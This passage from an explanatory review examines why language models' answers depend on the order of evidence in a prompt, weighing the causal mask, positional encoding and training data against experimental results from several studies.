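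Other results for reasoning models are mixed. Zhou and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 on their aligned and reversed problems, with a cap on the length of its reasoning. The model was more likely to solve an aligned problem than a reversed one at least once in several attempts, but the differences were marginal when the majority of attempts had to be right. *RiddleBench* (2025) reports a clearer loss on its puzzles. Shuffling the clues lowered the accuracy of QwQ 32B from 42.5 to 35.8 per cent on family-relationship puzzles and from 17.7 to 14.0 per cent on seating puzzles. Shuffling can also break references between sentences written to be read in sequence, so some of this loss may be due to less readable text.

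Reordering can also improve performance. In *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026), models had to decide whether a set of logical statements could all be true together. Randomly shuffling the statements changed performance significantly in every type of problem and improved it in one. The paper suggests that related statements placed side by side had formed misleading patterns, which the shuffle broke up. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) finds that most of the tested models committed fewer human-like fallacies when the premises were reversed, an effect similar to one seen in people.

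Order matters least when the prompt already contains most of the reasoning. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) gave models a finished chain of reasoning with its lines shuffled and asked for the answer. Completely shuffling the lines did not change the accuracy of GPT-OSS-120B or DeepSeek-V3.1 on a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. Extracting an answer from finished reasoning is much easier than building the reasoning from scattered premises.

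A model can evidently register the order of the evidence in detail in its hidden states and still answer correctly. Tao (2026), in *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, gave 16 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters 100 small problems, each with its rules in 50 different orders. The more accurate models tended to keep the orders further apart in their hidden states, with rank correlations between accuracy and separation of 0.62 to 0.86 in three versions of the task. The weakest correlation became inconclusive after an adjustment for model size, and the measure of separation may partly reflect superficial traces of position.

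### Which effects fit the causal mask?

The mask matters most directly when an early item can't be interpreted without a later one, as with a sensor reading that precedes its unit, or Thomas's money. The tokens of "half of the remaining bills" cannot attend to the later sentence about the ten lost bills, so their hidden states cannot represent the right number. Questions that draw on several documents can have the same structure, when one document mentions a person whom only the next one identifies. Multiple-choice prompts can have it too, when the context comes last. According to *Lost in the Prompt Order* (Ok and Lee, 2026), the mask then keeps the answer options from attending to the context. However, later tokens can attend to both items, so the mask alone doesn't explain why the model fails to combine them.

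It is less clear whether causal masking explains the effect of premise order. In the example prompts that Chen and colleagues print, the facts about Alice come after all the rules in either order, so the model can't use those facts when it encodes the rules. Reordering the rules changes whether the model can attend to the rule that establishes another rule's condition when it encodes that other rule. In reverse order it can't do so for any rule in the proof, so if that missing context caused the errors, models should do worst in reverse order. PaLM 2-L did, but GPT-4-turbo generally did better in reverse order than in the other orders that departed from the proof. A tendency to use rules in the order of the prompt would explain the invented facts equally well, and a model could learn that tendency from its training text. Chen and colleagues leave open whether the models' design or their training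 is responsible.

A general pull towards the first or last item has even more possible causes. In the EDB-Bio position test, the key summary makes sense by itself and its neighbours are neutral, so it loses little by coming first. The mask could also give an early item more influence by letting more tokens attend to it, but positional encoding or the habits of human writers could produce a similar pull. The mask alone does not determine the size of the pull. Qwen3 has the same weights and mask with and without a chain of thought, but its shift was 0.69 decibans in one mode and 0.20 in the other.

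## What happens when the context comes after the question and the answer options?

Multiple-choice reading tests make it easy to change where the evidence appears relative to the question. Each prompt contains a passage with the evidence (the *context*), a question about it and several answer options. A *context-first* prompt gives the context, then the question, then the options (CQO in the literature), while a *context-last* prompt gives the question, then the options, then the context (QOC). Both contain the same information, so an ideal reader would score equally well on them.

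Decoder-only models score much worse when the context comes last. Ok and Lee tested 21 models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Gemma 2 families. Average accuracy was 69.26 per cent on context-first prompts and 54.54 per cent on context-last ones, compared with 25 per cent for guessing among four options. They attribute this gap of 14.72 points to the causal mask, which keeps the options from attending to a passage that follows them. Their experiments support this explanation. But the mask also lets a late passage attend to the question and the options, and the explanation does not show why most models gain so little from that.

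### Where the gap is large and where it is small

Every prompt ended with "Among A to D, the answer is:". The researchers took whichever of the four letters had the highest next-token probability as the model's answer, so the model could not write out any reasoning.

| Dataset | Source of the questions | Context first | Context last | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA | civil service logic exam | 39.08% | 32.94% | 6.1 |
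| SciQ | crowdsourced science questions | 94.16% | 86.89% | 7.3 |
| RACE-M | middle-school English exams | 74.32% | 49.57% | 24.8 |
| RACE-H | high-school English exams | 69.48% | 48.76% | 20.7 |

The passages in the two RACE datasets are several times as long as those in the others, and Ok and Lee conclude that longer passages widen the gap. The pattern could also have other causes. Accuracy on LogiQA is low in both orders, which leaves little room for a drop, and many SciQ questions can be answered without the passage. Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial Google model tested separately, answered 92.7 per cent of the SciQ questions from the question and options alone.

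The gap also depends on which option is correct. It is 22.4 points for A and 9.9 points for D. The mask hides a later passage from option D as completely as from option A, so something else must cause this difference. One possible cause is distance, since later options are nearer to the passage, as Ok and Lee point out. Another is a preference for the last letter when the model is unsure.

### Unfamiliar format, forgotten options or the mask

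Ok and Lee considered three explanations. One is that models handle context-last prompts badly because they are less common in training data than context-first prompts. To test this, they compared nine base models, trained only to predict text, with versions further trained to follow instructions. Instruction data tends to put the context first, so if this were the cause, the instruction-tuned versions should have shown a larger gap. Their average gap was 14.12 points, compared with 14.70 for the base models.

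They also placed up to five solved examples, in the same context-last order, before the test question. Five examples raised context-last accuracy from 54.54 to 57.63 per cent, still far below the context-first score. A few models gained much more; the smallest Qwen3 model improved by 11 points.

These tests make it unlikely that instruction tuning creates the gap. They provide less evidence about pretraining, which both versions of each model share. The pretraining data may already include a great many passages followed by questions, and five examples are very few by comparison.

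Models can still repeat the answer options after a long passage, which counts against the next explanation, that the passage makes them lose track of the options. Ok and Lee asked models to repeat each option word for word, and the models succeeded 94.7 per cent of the time with the context last and 93.5 per cent with the context first. However, a model that can copy an option on request may not consult it when choosing an answer.

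The remaining explanation is the causal mask. The researchers found that when the passage came last, deleting it barely changed accuracy, which suggests that it had little effect on the models' answers. They also used a gradient-based method to estimate how much each input token affected the output. The passage accounted for 79.7 per cent of the total effect when it came first and 33.5 per cent when it came last.

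The deletion test shows that these models made little use of a late passage, but the mask doesn't prevent them from using one. Other models in the same study benefited from a late passage. Gemini scored 66.4 per cent without the passage and 75.5 per cent with it last.

A passage placed after the question helped even more when there were no answer options. Ten of the open models answered questions from SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset, in their own words. Their average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer on a scale of 0 to 100, was 17.3 with no passage, 49.5 with the passage after the question and 61.2 with the passage before it. Adding the passage after the question therefore raised the score by about 32 points, and placing it before the question raised it by about 12 more.

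### Which tokens does the mask block?

The formal part of the argument uses the rule that a hidden state depends only on its own token and earlier ones. Write $Q$ for the question, $O$ for the options, $C$ for the context and $h_O$ for the hidden states of the options. In a context-last prompt,

$$h_O^{\mathrm{QOC}} = f(Q,O), \qquad\text{so}\qquad I\!\left(h_O^{\mathrm{QOC}};\,C \mid Q,O\right)=0 .$$

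Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Given the question and the options, the options' hidden states contain no additional information about the passage. In a context-first prompt, $h_O = f(C,Q,O)$, so these states can contain such information.

This result is correct. Ok and Lee infer from it that the model has to compare the options with the evidence at the final step alone, which they call a single-step bottleneck. That doesn't follow, because the prompt contains other tokens besides the option tokens and the answer position. The table shows what each part of the prompt can attend to, leaving out the limits within a part.

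| Part of the prompt | Context first | Context last |
|---|---|---|
| Context | context | **question, options, context** |
| Question | context, question | question |
| Options | **context, question, options** | question, options |
| Final cue and answer position | everything | everything |

Suppose the question is "What did Mara see by the river?", option B is "an otter", and the passage says that Mara saw an otter. If the passage comes last, its word "otter" can attend to the question and to option B. The hidden state of that word can then represent a match with B before the final step, and the answer position can attend to it. The words "Among A to D, the answer is:" also provide several tokens that can attend to the whole prompt.

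In context-last prompts, the causal mask stops option tokens from attending to the context, but context tokens can still attend to the options. One sentence in the paper reverses this, stating that the option tokens "receive exactly zero attention from context tokens".

The direction matters because the same reasoning applies to context-first prompts. There the hidden states of the passage are $h_C = f(C)$, and therefore

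$$I\!\left(h_C^{\mathrm{CQO}};\,Q,O \mid C\right)=0 .$$

When the passage comes first, the model encodes it without access to the question or the options, whereas when the passage comes last, the model encodes the options without access to the passage. The formula gives no reason to expect the second limitation to do more harm than the first. Ok and Lee note that their result limits the hidden states, not the prediction, and that an ideal final step could in principle compensate. Experiments are needed to determine whether real models do so.

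### Changing what the options can use

Three interventions changed the options' access to the passage directly. The accuracies are averages over all 21 models and four datasets.

| Starting prompt | Intervention | Before | After | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context first | block attention from options to context | 69.26% | 42.46% | −26.8 |
| Context last | copy in option states from a context-first run | 54.54% | 60.49% | +6.0 |
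| Context last | repeat the options after the context | 54.54% | 62.76% | +8.2 |

For the first intervention, Ok and Lee extended the mask so that option tokens could no longer attend to an earlier passage. Accuracy fell to 12 points below the context-last level of 54.54 per cent. If missing access were the whole cause of the gap, accuracy should have fallen only to about that level.

Averages by model family help to explain the excess. The paper's main text reports similar drops for the three families, between 25 and 28 points, but the per-model results in its appendix give average drops of 40.1 points for Qwen, 12.6 for Llama and 11.5 for Gemma. Nine of the eleven Qwen models fell to between 23 and 31 per cent, which is close to guessing and far below what they score on ordinary context-last prompts. The block probably disrupted more in those models than their use of the evidence.

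The Llama results fit the mask explanation very well. With the block in place, these models averaged 51.9 per cent on context-first prompts, almost the same as their 51.5 per cent on context-last prompts. Blocking attention from the options to the passage was enough to reproduce the gap. The comparison also suggests that the Llama models gained little from a late passage's ability to attend to the options, since the blocked prompt does not offer that ability and they scored no worse. (The match is not perfect, because in the blocked prompt some information can still pass from the passage to the options through the question.)

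The second intervention is *activation patching*, which copies hidden states from one run of a model into another to test what those states cause. Ok and Lee ran each problem in both orders. Then, in roughly the second half of the layers, they replaced the hidden states of the answer options in the context-last run with those from the context-first run. Accuracy rose by 9.2 points on average in the Qwen models and 7.5 in the Gemma models, but fell by 1.0 in the Llama models. The Llama results had best matched the explanation under blocking, but only the Gemma models behaved roughly as expected in both tests.

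Even a gain from patching is hard to interpret. The copied states come from a run in which the options had already attended to the passage, so they may already encode the model's answer, which patching would then copy into the other run. The gain shows that the copied states contain useful information, but not that their absence caused the original error.

Repeating the options after the passage is the simplest change, since it needs no access to the model's internals. It closed a little over half the gap and raised average accuracy for each of the 21 models. The second copy of the options can attend to the passage, as the explanation requires, but it is also right next to the answer position, and that closeness could account for some of the gain. A control prompt with both copies before the passage would help separate the two effects.

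### Letting the model reason first

A chain of thought adds tokens after the prompt that can attend to all of it. With a chain of thought, the accuracy gap between the two orders in the 21 models shrank from 14.72 to 7.47 points. The gap narrowed because accuracy fell more with the context first (by 11.2 points, to 58.11 per cent) than with the context last (by 3.9 points, to 50.64 per cent).

Ok and Lee caution that these absolute scores are not comparable with the earlier ones, because here they extracted the answer from generated text instead of comparing four probabilities. They also list a limit of 16 output tokens for all experiments. If that limit applied to the chain-of-thought runs, the models had almost no room to reason.

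The Gemini 3 Flash results are better evidence, since the researchers extracted the model's answers from generated text both with and without a chain of thought. With its built-in reasoning mode off, the model scored 87.35 per cent with the context first and 75.50 per cent with the context last, a gap of 11.84 points. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the scores rose to 92.90 and 90.93 per cent, and the gap fell to 1.97 points. Asking for step-by-step reasoning therefore recovered most of the original loss without reordering the prompt.

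### Models with other designs

If the mask causes the gap, models that can attend in both directions should not have one. The study compared several designs.

| Model | How it reads the prompt | Context first | Context last | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-Small | both directions | 52.74% | 49.20% | 3.54 |
| Flan-T5-XL | both directions | 77.40% | 76.01% | 1.39 |
| Six BERT-type models (average) | both directions | 21.7% | 21.7% | about 0 |
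| Dream 7B (instruction-tuned) | both directions within a block | 79.60% | 78.10% | 1.50 |
| FalconMamba-7B (instruction-tuned) | left to right, without softmax attention | 73.97% | 55.23% | 18.74 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B (LogiQA only) | left to right, two kinds of attention | 66.82% | 46.70% | 20.12 |

The BERT-type models (BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT) read in both directions and fill in missing words. Ok and Lee cite the near-zero gap between the two orders in these models as evidence that the causal mask is responsible for the gap in decoder-only models. But the BERT-type models scored below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. A model that cannot do the task will do equally badly in either order, so its zero gap is uninformative. In their appendix, Ok and Lee set aside a group of small Mamba models for this reason.

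Flan-T5 and Dream are much better evidence because they can do the task. The average gap over four sizes of Flan-T5 was 2.30 points. Dream is a diffusion language model, which produces text by repeatedly refining a block of tokens instead of adding one token at a time. It scored about 61 per cent without the passage, so it made good use of the passage in both orders. But as with the earlier comparison of Llama 2 and Flan-T5, this comparison can't isolate the effect of the mask because the models' training also differed.

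FalconMamba is a state-space model with no attention mask. It processes text from left to right and carries forward a compressed summary of what came before. Its large gap shows that the problem is not specific to the transformer's attention step, and Ok and Lee conclude that any strictly left-to-right design will have it.

FalconMamba did slightly worse with the passage last than with no passage at all (55.2 against 57.1 per cent). This is puzzling because a model that must compress a passage as it reads should benefit from knowing the question in advance, since it can then keep the relevant parts. With the passage last, the model had to process the options before seeing the passage, but it also failed to benefit from already knowing the question.

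### The case for putting the question first

In a decoder-only model, a question that comes before the evidence can affect how the model encodes all of that evidence. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Lost in the Middle* by placing the question both before and after the data. In one task, models had to find the value for a given key in a long list of random key-value pairs. With 300 pairs and the key only at the end, the accuracy of GPT-3.5-Turbo (16K) was as low as 45.6 per cent for some positions of the matching pair. With the key both before and after the list, it answered perfectly, and all the other models came close.

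Both versions included the final copy of the key, so the added copy at the front made the difference, plausibly because each pair in the list could now attend to the key and register a match. The single-step argument leaves out this kind of early comparison.

The benefit did not extend to questions about a set of documents, where Liu and colleagues found that performance improved slightly when the relevant document came first and declined slightly otherwise. This may be because recognising an exact copy of a random key is much simpler than recognising which sentence answers a question.

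Putting the question before the context, without repeating it at the end, usually lowers accuracy. In *It Is Not About What You Say* (2024), Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense compared the two orders in four models on three reading-comprehension datasets without answer options. Average accuracy was 36.44 per cent with the question first and 49.90 per cent with the context first. On one dataset, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, scored 33.3 per cent with the question first and 64.5 per cent with the context first.

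Part of this difference may arise because the prompts contained only a labelled question and a labelled passage, with no final cue to answer. A question-first prompt therefore ended with the passage, and the model might have continued the passage instead of answering. Ok and Lee's multiple-choice prompts always ended with a cue, so this problem does not affect their main result.

Small changes to the format affected accuracy as much as the order did. When Shaier and colleagues put "emphasize" tags around the passage, GPT-J's question-first accuracy rose from 33.3 to 69.0 per cent, higher than its score with the context first and no tags. The question still could not attend to the passage, so that restriction cannot have made the low score inevitable. Four of five newer models did better with the context first, but MPT-7B-Instruct did better with the question first, scoring 25.0 per cent compared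 with 13.0 per cent.

Retrieval systems, which search a collection for relevant passages and add them to a prompt, can also put the question before or after the context. Ok and Lee gave ten models the correct passage followed by four similar but unhelpful ones. The average F1 score was 39.9 with the question after the passages and 24.7 with the question before them. The extra passages increased the disadvantage of putting the question first, although a model can then use the question to assess each passage's relevance while processing it.

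### Does the model use a question that comes first?

Experiments with images suggest that a question placed before the evidence can shape how a model encodes that evidence and still influence the answer too little. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues, 2026) studied vision-language models, whose decoder processes an image as a long series of tokens alongside the text. On NaturalBench, a demanding set of questions about images, Qwen3-VL-8B answered every question in a group correctly 27.0 per cent of the time when the question came first and 35.1 per cent when it came last.

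Putting the question first changed the image's hidden states. Their average similarity to the states for the image alone was 0.86 with the question first and 0.91 with the question last. Some image tokens also moved closer to concepts from the question. But attention from the answer position to the question peaked at 0.068 when the question came first, compared with 0.148 when it came last.

The researchers then blocked attention from the answer position to one part of the prompt at a time. When the question came last, blocking it lowered accuracy by 5.6 points, and blocking the image had no effect. When the question came first, blocking it had no effect, and blocking the image lowered accuracy by 9.6 points. The block removed only the direct connection, so an early question could still influence the answer through the image tokens that had attended to it. The question-first result is consistent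 with this.

Repeating the question after the image raised NaturalBench accuracy to 35.0 per cent, about the same as with the question last. The causal mask prevents the second copy from changing the image states, so they were identical to those in the question-first prompt. The model's encoding of the image therefore cannot explain the lower accuracy with the question first. On Winoground, a harder test of matching images to captions, repeating the question got 37.5 per cent of groups correct, against 31.8 per cent with the question last.

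Gemma-3-27B was an exception and scored almost the same on NaturalBench in both orders. Its image tokens can attend to one another in both directions, but the model was also the largest in the study, so Abhinandan and colleagues could not tell which property explained the result.

In text, an early question may not change the encoding of the evidence in a useful way. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, trained simple classifiers to read facts about a word's spelling, such as its last letter, from the hidden states of 16 models. In a test with criteria fixed in advance, placing a question before a word changed the word's encoding no more than an arbitrary two-word change to the preceding text did. Spelling is a narrow case, because much of that information is already in the vector a model looks up for each token. Still, the result shows that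 placing the question first does not guarantee that a model will use it when encoding the evidence.

Training on a particular task may remove some of the imbalance. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Analyze NLP Classification Tasks* (2024) measured how strongly the question and the context each influenced the predictions of a Llama-2 model fine-tuned on multiple-choice reading. Reversing the order of the question and context did not change the influence of either. Llama-2 has the same causal mask as the models that neglected context placed after the question, though the paper measured influence rather than accuracy.

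## Is the cause the mask, the positional encoding or the training data?

Reordering the evidence in a decoder-only model's prompt changes both the position numbers of each item and the set of earlier tokens its tokens can attend to. How the model responds to either change depends on its weights, which it learned mostly from text whose order matters. Shuffling a prompt therefore can't separate the effects of the mask, the positional encoding and the training data. Several groups have tried to separate them by changing one and keeping the others fixed.

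### Changing only the position numbers

The clearest evidence that positional encoding matters comes from an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) gave the model 64 problems, each with 16 examples whose order carried no information, and measured its prediction of what came next. They shuffled each problem's examples into 16 orders and compared three ways of numbering the positions, keeping the weights and tokens fixed.

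Normally the position numbers continue from one example to the next. In the reset condition, every example starts again from the same number, which preserves the order of tokens within an example but removes the example's place in the list. In a control condition, each example starts from a random number. The researchers also ran a second task in which the first example had a special meaning, so order did matter. Loss in the table is the average negative log-probability of the correct answer, and lower is better.

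| Task | Position numbers | Variance across orders | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order irrelevant | normal | 0.00511 | 0.616 |
| Order irrelevant | reset in each example | 0.00024 | 0.636 |
| Order irrelevant | random start for each example | 0.00534 | 0.683 |
| First example special | normal | 0.00217 | 0.124 |
| First example special | reset in each example | 0.01049 | 0.660 |
| First example special | random start for each example | 0.02020 | 0.379 |

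When order was irrelevant, resetting the positions cut the variance about 21-fold. The standard deviation fell from 0.071 to 0.016, or about 4.6-fold. Random starting numbers did not reduce the variance, so the reduction came from giving the examples equal positions rather than from disturbing the model. The reset also raised the loss slightly.

In the second task, the reset raised the loss from 0.12 to 0.66, close to the 0.69 that a model would get by giving two answers equal probability. The mask was still in place, and in principle it still distinguished the first example, whose tokens could not attend to any of the others. Qwen2.5-7B evidently made little use of that difference. It had learned to rely on its positional encoding and had no chance to adapt to the reset.

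The experiment does not show that the encoding causes 95 per cent of order dependence and the mask 5 per cent. It has no condition that changes the mask, and the two can interact, so the mask might have a large effect only when the position numbers also differ. The task also favours the encoding as an explanation, because its examples each contribute separately to the prediction, whereas the mask should matter most for items like the sensor reading and its unit.

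The same study suggests that a masked model can handle separate contributions well. Chlon and colleagues trained linear probes (simple models that estimate a quantity from hidden states) to recover how many symbols had appeared in a sequence of zeros and ones, and how many were ones. In both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probes recovered the two counts with an $R^2$ of 0.9998 (1 is perfect). This score is probably inflated, because a running count grows with the length of the sequence. Probes for the proportion of ones, which doesn't grow with length, reached 0.90 and 0.78.

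Activation patching then showed that Qwen2.5-7B uses the count. Copying a four-dimensional component of the layer 24 hidden state from one sequence into another moved the prediction 88 per cent of the way to the source sequence's prediction. Random components of matching size had almost no effect. The total count is the same in any order, and a model can build it up from left to right without any early token attending to a later one.

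### Models trained without positional encoding

Chlon and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch on random binary sequences to test whether positional encoding causes order dependence. One model had no positional encoding, and each of the others had one of four common kinds. They measured how much each model's prediction varied over 500 orderings of the same symbols. Without an encoding, the variance was about $3.7\times10^{-16}$, which is zero apart from rounding. With an encoding, it was between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-6}$. They conclude that the order dependence comes from the encoding, not the architecture.

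That conclusion depends on whether the models had a causal mask. The paper's table of settings lists four layers, four attention heads and a pooled readout from a special summary token, but no causal mask. It describes this design as permutation-invariant without positional encoding. Four masked layers would not generally be permutation-invariant, because two are enough to make the answer depend on order, as the toy model with answers of 0.75 and 0.25 showed. Pooling the hidden states would not remove this dependence, since the average over the toy model's two evidence tokens also differs between the orders.

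*Breaking Symmetry When Training Transformers* (2024) notes that a transformer with neither causal attention nor positional encoding gives the same next-token prediction for any order of the earlier tokens. An unmasked model without positional encoding would therefore have zero variance even before training. Training might bring a masked model close to zero too, but is unlikely to bring it to the limit of numerical precision, so the models were almost certainly unmasked. The experiment shows that positional encoding can create order dependence without a mask, but it can't rule out that a mask creates it too.

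The small models with a positional encoding had a variance of at most about $10^{-6}$, less than a thousandth of Qwen2.5-7B's with normal positions. Qwen2.5-7B also has a positional encoding, but the small models had seen only data whose order was irrelevant. The comparison is loose because the models also differ in size and probably in masking, but it suggests that an encoding has little effect on the answer when using it does not help the model during training.

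### What the mask contributes by itself

Experiments on language show that a model with a causal mask can recover word order without any positional encoding. In *DecBERT*, Luo, Xi and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer decoder on Wikipedia text with and without position embeddings. They also trained BERT, which normally reads in both directions, and a version of it with causal masks in the first two of its twelve layers. The table gives perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between. The decoder and the BERT models have different tasks, so perplexities can be compared only within a row or between the two BERT rows.

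| Model | Causal mask | Without position embeddings | With position embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder, English | all layers | 23.52 | 23.37 |
| Decoder, Chinese | all layers | 12.96 | 12.75 |
| BERT | none | 353.97 | 4.28 |
| BERT | first two layers | 4.59 | 4.12 |

Removing the positional embeddings barely affected the decoders but made ordinary BERT almost useless, because its input then showed which words were present but not their order. Adding masks to two of BERT's layers recovered nearly all of the lost performance. BERT with both the masks and the embeddings performed slightly better than the original.

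Irie points out that by 2019 researchers had already trained language models of up to 112 layers without positional encodings, and that later papers rediscovered that this was possible. In the trained models, the first layer attended mainly to the newest token and the second spread its attention evenly over the whole context.

This evidence establishes that the mask carries information about order. A model needs that information to read a sentence, so it doesn't follow that the mask also distorts how a model weighs evidence. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* addresses the distortion directly. It proves that in a deep network made only of masked attention layers, the first token eventually dominates. If $P^{(t)}_{ij}$ is the share of token $i$'s context that comes from input token $j$ at depth $t$, then for every token after the first

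$$P^{(t)}_{ij} \le C\,\bigl(1-(j-1)\varepsilon\bigr)^{t},$$

where $C$ and $\varepsilon$ are constants between 0 and 1. The bound shrinks exponentially with depth, whatever the tokens mean. In real models, residual connections counteract this pull.

Positional encodings that favour nearby tokens pull in the opposite direction. For an encoding that reduces the attention score by $m$ for each token of distance, the same paper finds that the influence of a token peaks at a distance of about

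$$x^{*} = \frac{t}{e^{m}-1}.$$

With $m=0.8$, the value in the paper's experiments, the peak is about 8 tokens back at a depth of 10 and 16 at a depth of 20. A stronger encoding moves the peak towards recent tokens, and a deeper network moves it towards the beginning. A model's bias therefore depends on both encoding strength and depth, so the mask and the encoding don't contribute fixed shares of it.

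The paper tested this with small networks that were given eight labelled items and had to return the label of the one that matched a query. In training, the match was equally likely to be anywhere in the list. The test placed identical items at two positions, only one with the correct label, and compared accuracy when the correct one came earlier with accuracy when it came later. The networks favoured earlier positions, and adding layers strengthened this preference under every positional encoding. Because the training data had no positional bias, the preference here came from the architecture.

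Other runs used training data in which the match was always first or last. Networks with a positional encoding learned to favour both ends and did worst in the middle, as large language models often do with long prompts. A masked network without an encoding learned to favour only the beginning. When the training data favoured the middle, networks with an encoding learned that bias too. These results suggest that the mask creates a bias towards early items, while positional encoding lets a network learn whatever bias its data contain.

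MIT News' *Unpacking the bias of large language models* initially describes this work as discovering a root cause, but later names both design choices and training data as causes. Xinyi Wu, the study's first author, recommends fine-tuning a model whose data have a known bias, as well as adjusting its design. The networks in these experiments only had to find one matching item, so we can infer little from the results about how a model combines several pieces of evidence.

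### Fixing positions and mask, separately and together

In *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Cheng, Zhang and Qiu (2026) changed the position numbers and the mask independently in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a trained model that answers questions about images. They used 75 questions with four possible answers, removed the letters A to D, and tested all 24 orders of the answers. They reordered answer options rather than evidence, but the order should make no difference in either case.

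Suppose two of the options are "rain" and "snow". Fixing the position numbers gives "snow" the same numbers wherever it appears in the prompt. Fixing the mask means that whether "snow" can attend to "rain" doesn't depend on which comes first.

| Position numbers | Mask | Same answer in all 24 orders | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| follow the prompt | follows the prompt | 49.3% | 38.9% |
| fixed | follows the prompt | 20.0% | 28.7% |
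| follow the prompt | fixed | 26.7% | 30.2% |
| fixed | fixed | 96.0% | 32.4% |

Fixing either one alone made the model less consistent, while fixing both made it almost completely consistent. Fixing both in two other vision-language models, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.5, brought the same measure to 94.6 per cent.

The high figure for the joint intervention is almost mathematically guaranteed, because fixing both the position numbers and the mask makes the model perform the same calculation as if the options always came in one standard order. Only rounding can change the answer. The result confirms that the mask and the encoding together account for the order dependence, but it does not show how much each contributes.

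The single interventions are harder to interpret because they put the model in a situation that never occurs in training, where the position numbers can place "rain" before "snow" while the mask treats "snow" as the earlier item. Accuracy fell to about 29 and 30 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing, and a model that is nearly guessing will change its answer easily. The increase in inconsistency may reflect this conflict more than the separate effect of either component.

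This also helps to reconcile the result with the 21-fold reduction in Qwen2.5-7B. Chlon and colleagues gave every example the same starting position number, so the numbering no longer set an order that could conflict with the mask, whereas Cheng and colleagues kept a definite order that did conflict with it. One change to the positions can therefore help and the other do harm without contradiction, though the tasks and models also differ.

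A more local test in the same study seems to favour positional encoding, but it covers only the first layer of LLaVA, and the mask can't affect the last prompt token until the second. Fixing the positions of the options' keys in the first layer reduced the variation between orders at that token from 0.003 to about $10^{-7}$. The variation reached 0.16 by the final layer, more than 50 times the original first-layer value, and the mask can contribute in those later layers.

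Rounding is a small third source of order dependence. Computers add numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. Cheng and colleagues tested this by modifying a model so that the options share position numbers and can't attend to one another. The modified model gave consistent answers to 93.3 per cent of the questions at the usual 16-bit precision and to all of them at 32-bit precision. The unmodified model still gave consistent answers to only 48.0 per cent at 32-bit precision, so rounding explains very little of its sensitivity to order.

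Blocking attention between reordered items lowers accuracy when the model needs to combine them. With an image and a question about it, average accuracy fell by 15.9 points across three models and two datasets. Letting the image and question attend to each other, with the same shared positions, recovered 10.7 points on average. Consistency alone is therefore a poor measure of success, because a model can become less sensitive to order by losing access to useful context.

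### What training adds

Models with the same kind of mask and encoding can differ greatly in how much order costs them. To measure this cost, Chlon and colleagues compare a model's prediction for one order with its average prediction over many orders. Let $b$ be the ideal prediction, $q^g$ the model's prediction when the evidence comes in order $g$, and $\bar q$ the average of these predictions. Then

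$$\mathbb{E}_g\,D(b\,\|\,q^g) = D(b\,\|\,\bar q) + J, \qquad J \ge 0,$$

where $D$ is again the KL divergence. The left side is the average error from using a single order, and $J$ is the part that averaging would remove. Unlike the KL gap for whole sequences, $J$ concerns one prediction from a fixed body of evidence, so it measures the cost of answer order dependence directly.

For example, suppose the ideal probability of "yes" is 70 per cent and the model gives 80 per cent for one order and 60 per cent for the other. The average is right, so the first term is zero, and $J$ is about 0.025 nats (the unit of log loss with natural logarithms). The decomposition also limits how much an accurate model's predictions can depend on order. If the model's average error is 0.01 nats, the typical difference between its yes-or-no predictions for two random orders can be at most about 14 percentage points.

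Chlon and colleagues estimated the gain from averaging predictions over different evidence orders on 3,059 factual questions, each with 3 to 60 pieces of evidence. The gain was 0.104 nats per token for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.0098 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With a typical single order, Qwen assigned the correct token about 10 per cent less probability than the average over orders, and Llama about 1 per cent less. Predictions varied more across orders when there were more pieces of evidence. Both models have a causal mask and a rotary encoding, so these features alone can't explain the tenfold difference. Training is an obvious candidate, although the models also differ in design details.

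Order sensitivity can also do little harm in practice. On a general-knowledge test with eight worked examples in the prompt, averaging predictions over 16 orders reduced Qwen2.5-7B's loss by only 0.0023 nats and had no clear effect on accuracy. The averaged prediction got 359 questions wrong, and the model got 319 of those wrong in every order.

One can test the training explanation directly by training a model on reordered evidence and measuring how much order sensitivity remains. In *Towards Order Fairness*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary fine-tuning with fine-tuning on eight orders of every example. Their consistency rate is the share of eight random orders that produce the model's most common answer, averaged over questions. SearchQA requires a model to answer from retrieved documents, and GSM8K consists of school arithmetic problems.

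| Dataset | Model | Consistency, ordinary → reordered | Accuracy, ordinary → reordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA | Llama-3.2-3B | 81.2% → 86.5% | 58.8% → 56.3% |
| SearchQA | Gemma-3-4B | 78.1% → 83.9% | 59.7% → 58.7% |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.2-3B | 56.9% → 59.0% | 22.8% → 14.4% |
| GSM8K | Gemma-3-4B | 44.4% → 48.3% | 15.2% → 12.2% |

The reordered examples closed a little over a quarter of the gap to perfect consistency on SearchQA, and less than a tenth on GSM8K. Accuracy fell in all four cases, and Chu and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to give the same wrong answer more consistently. They propose reinforcement learning instead, with a reward only for correct answers. The answers to a question get more weight in training when their average accuracy across all orders is higher than that of other questions, so giving the same wrong answer consistently brings no benefit.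 They report that this method improves both accuracy and stability.

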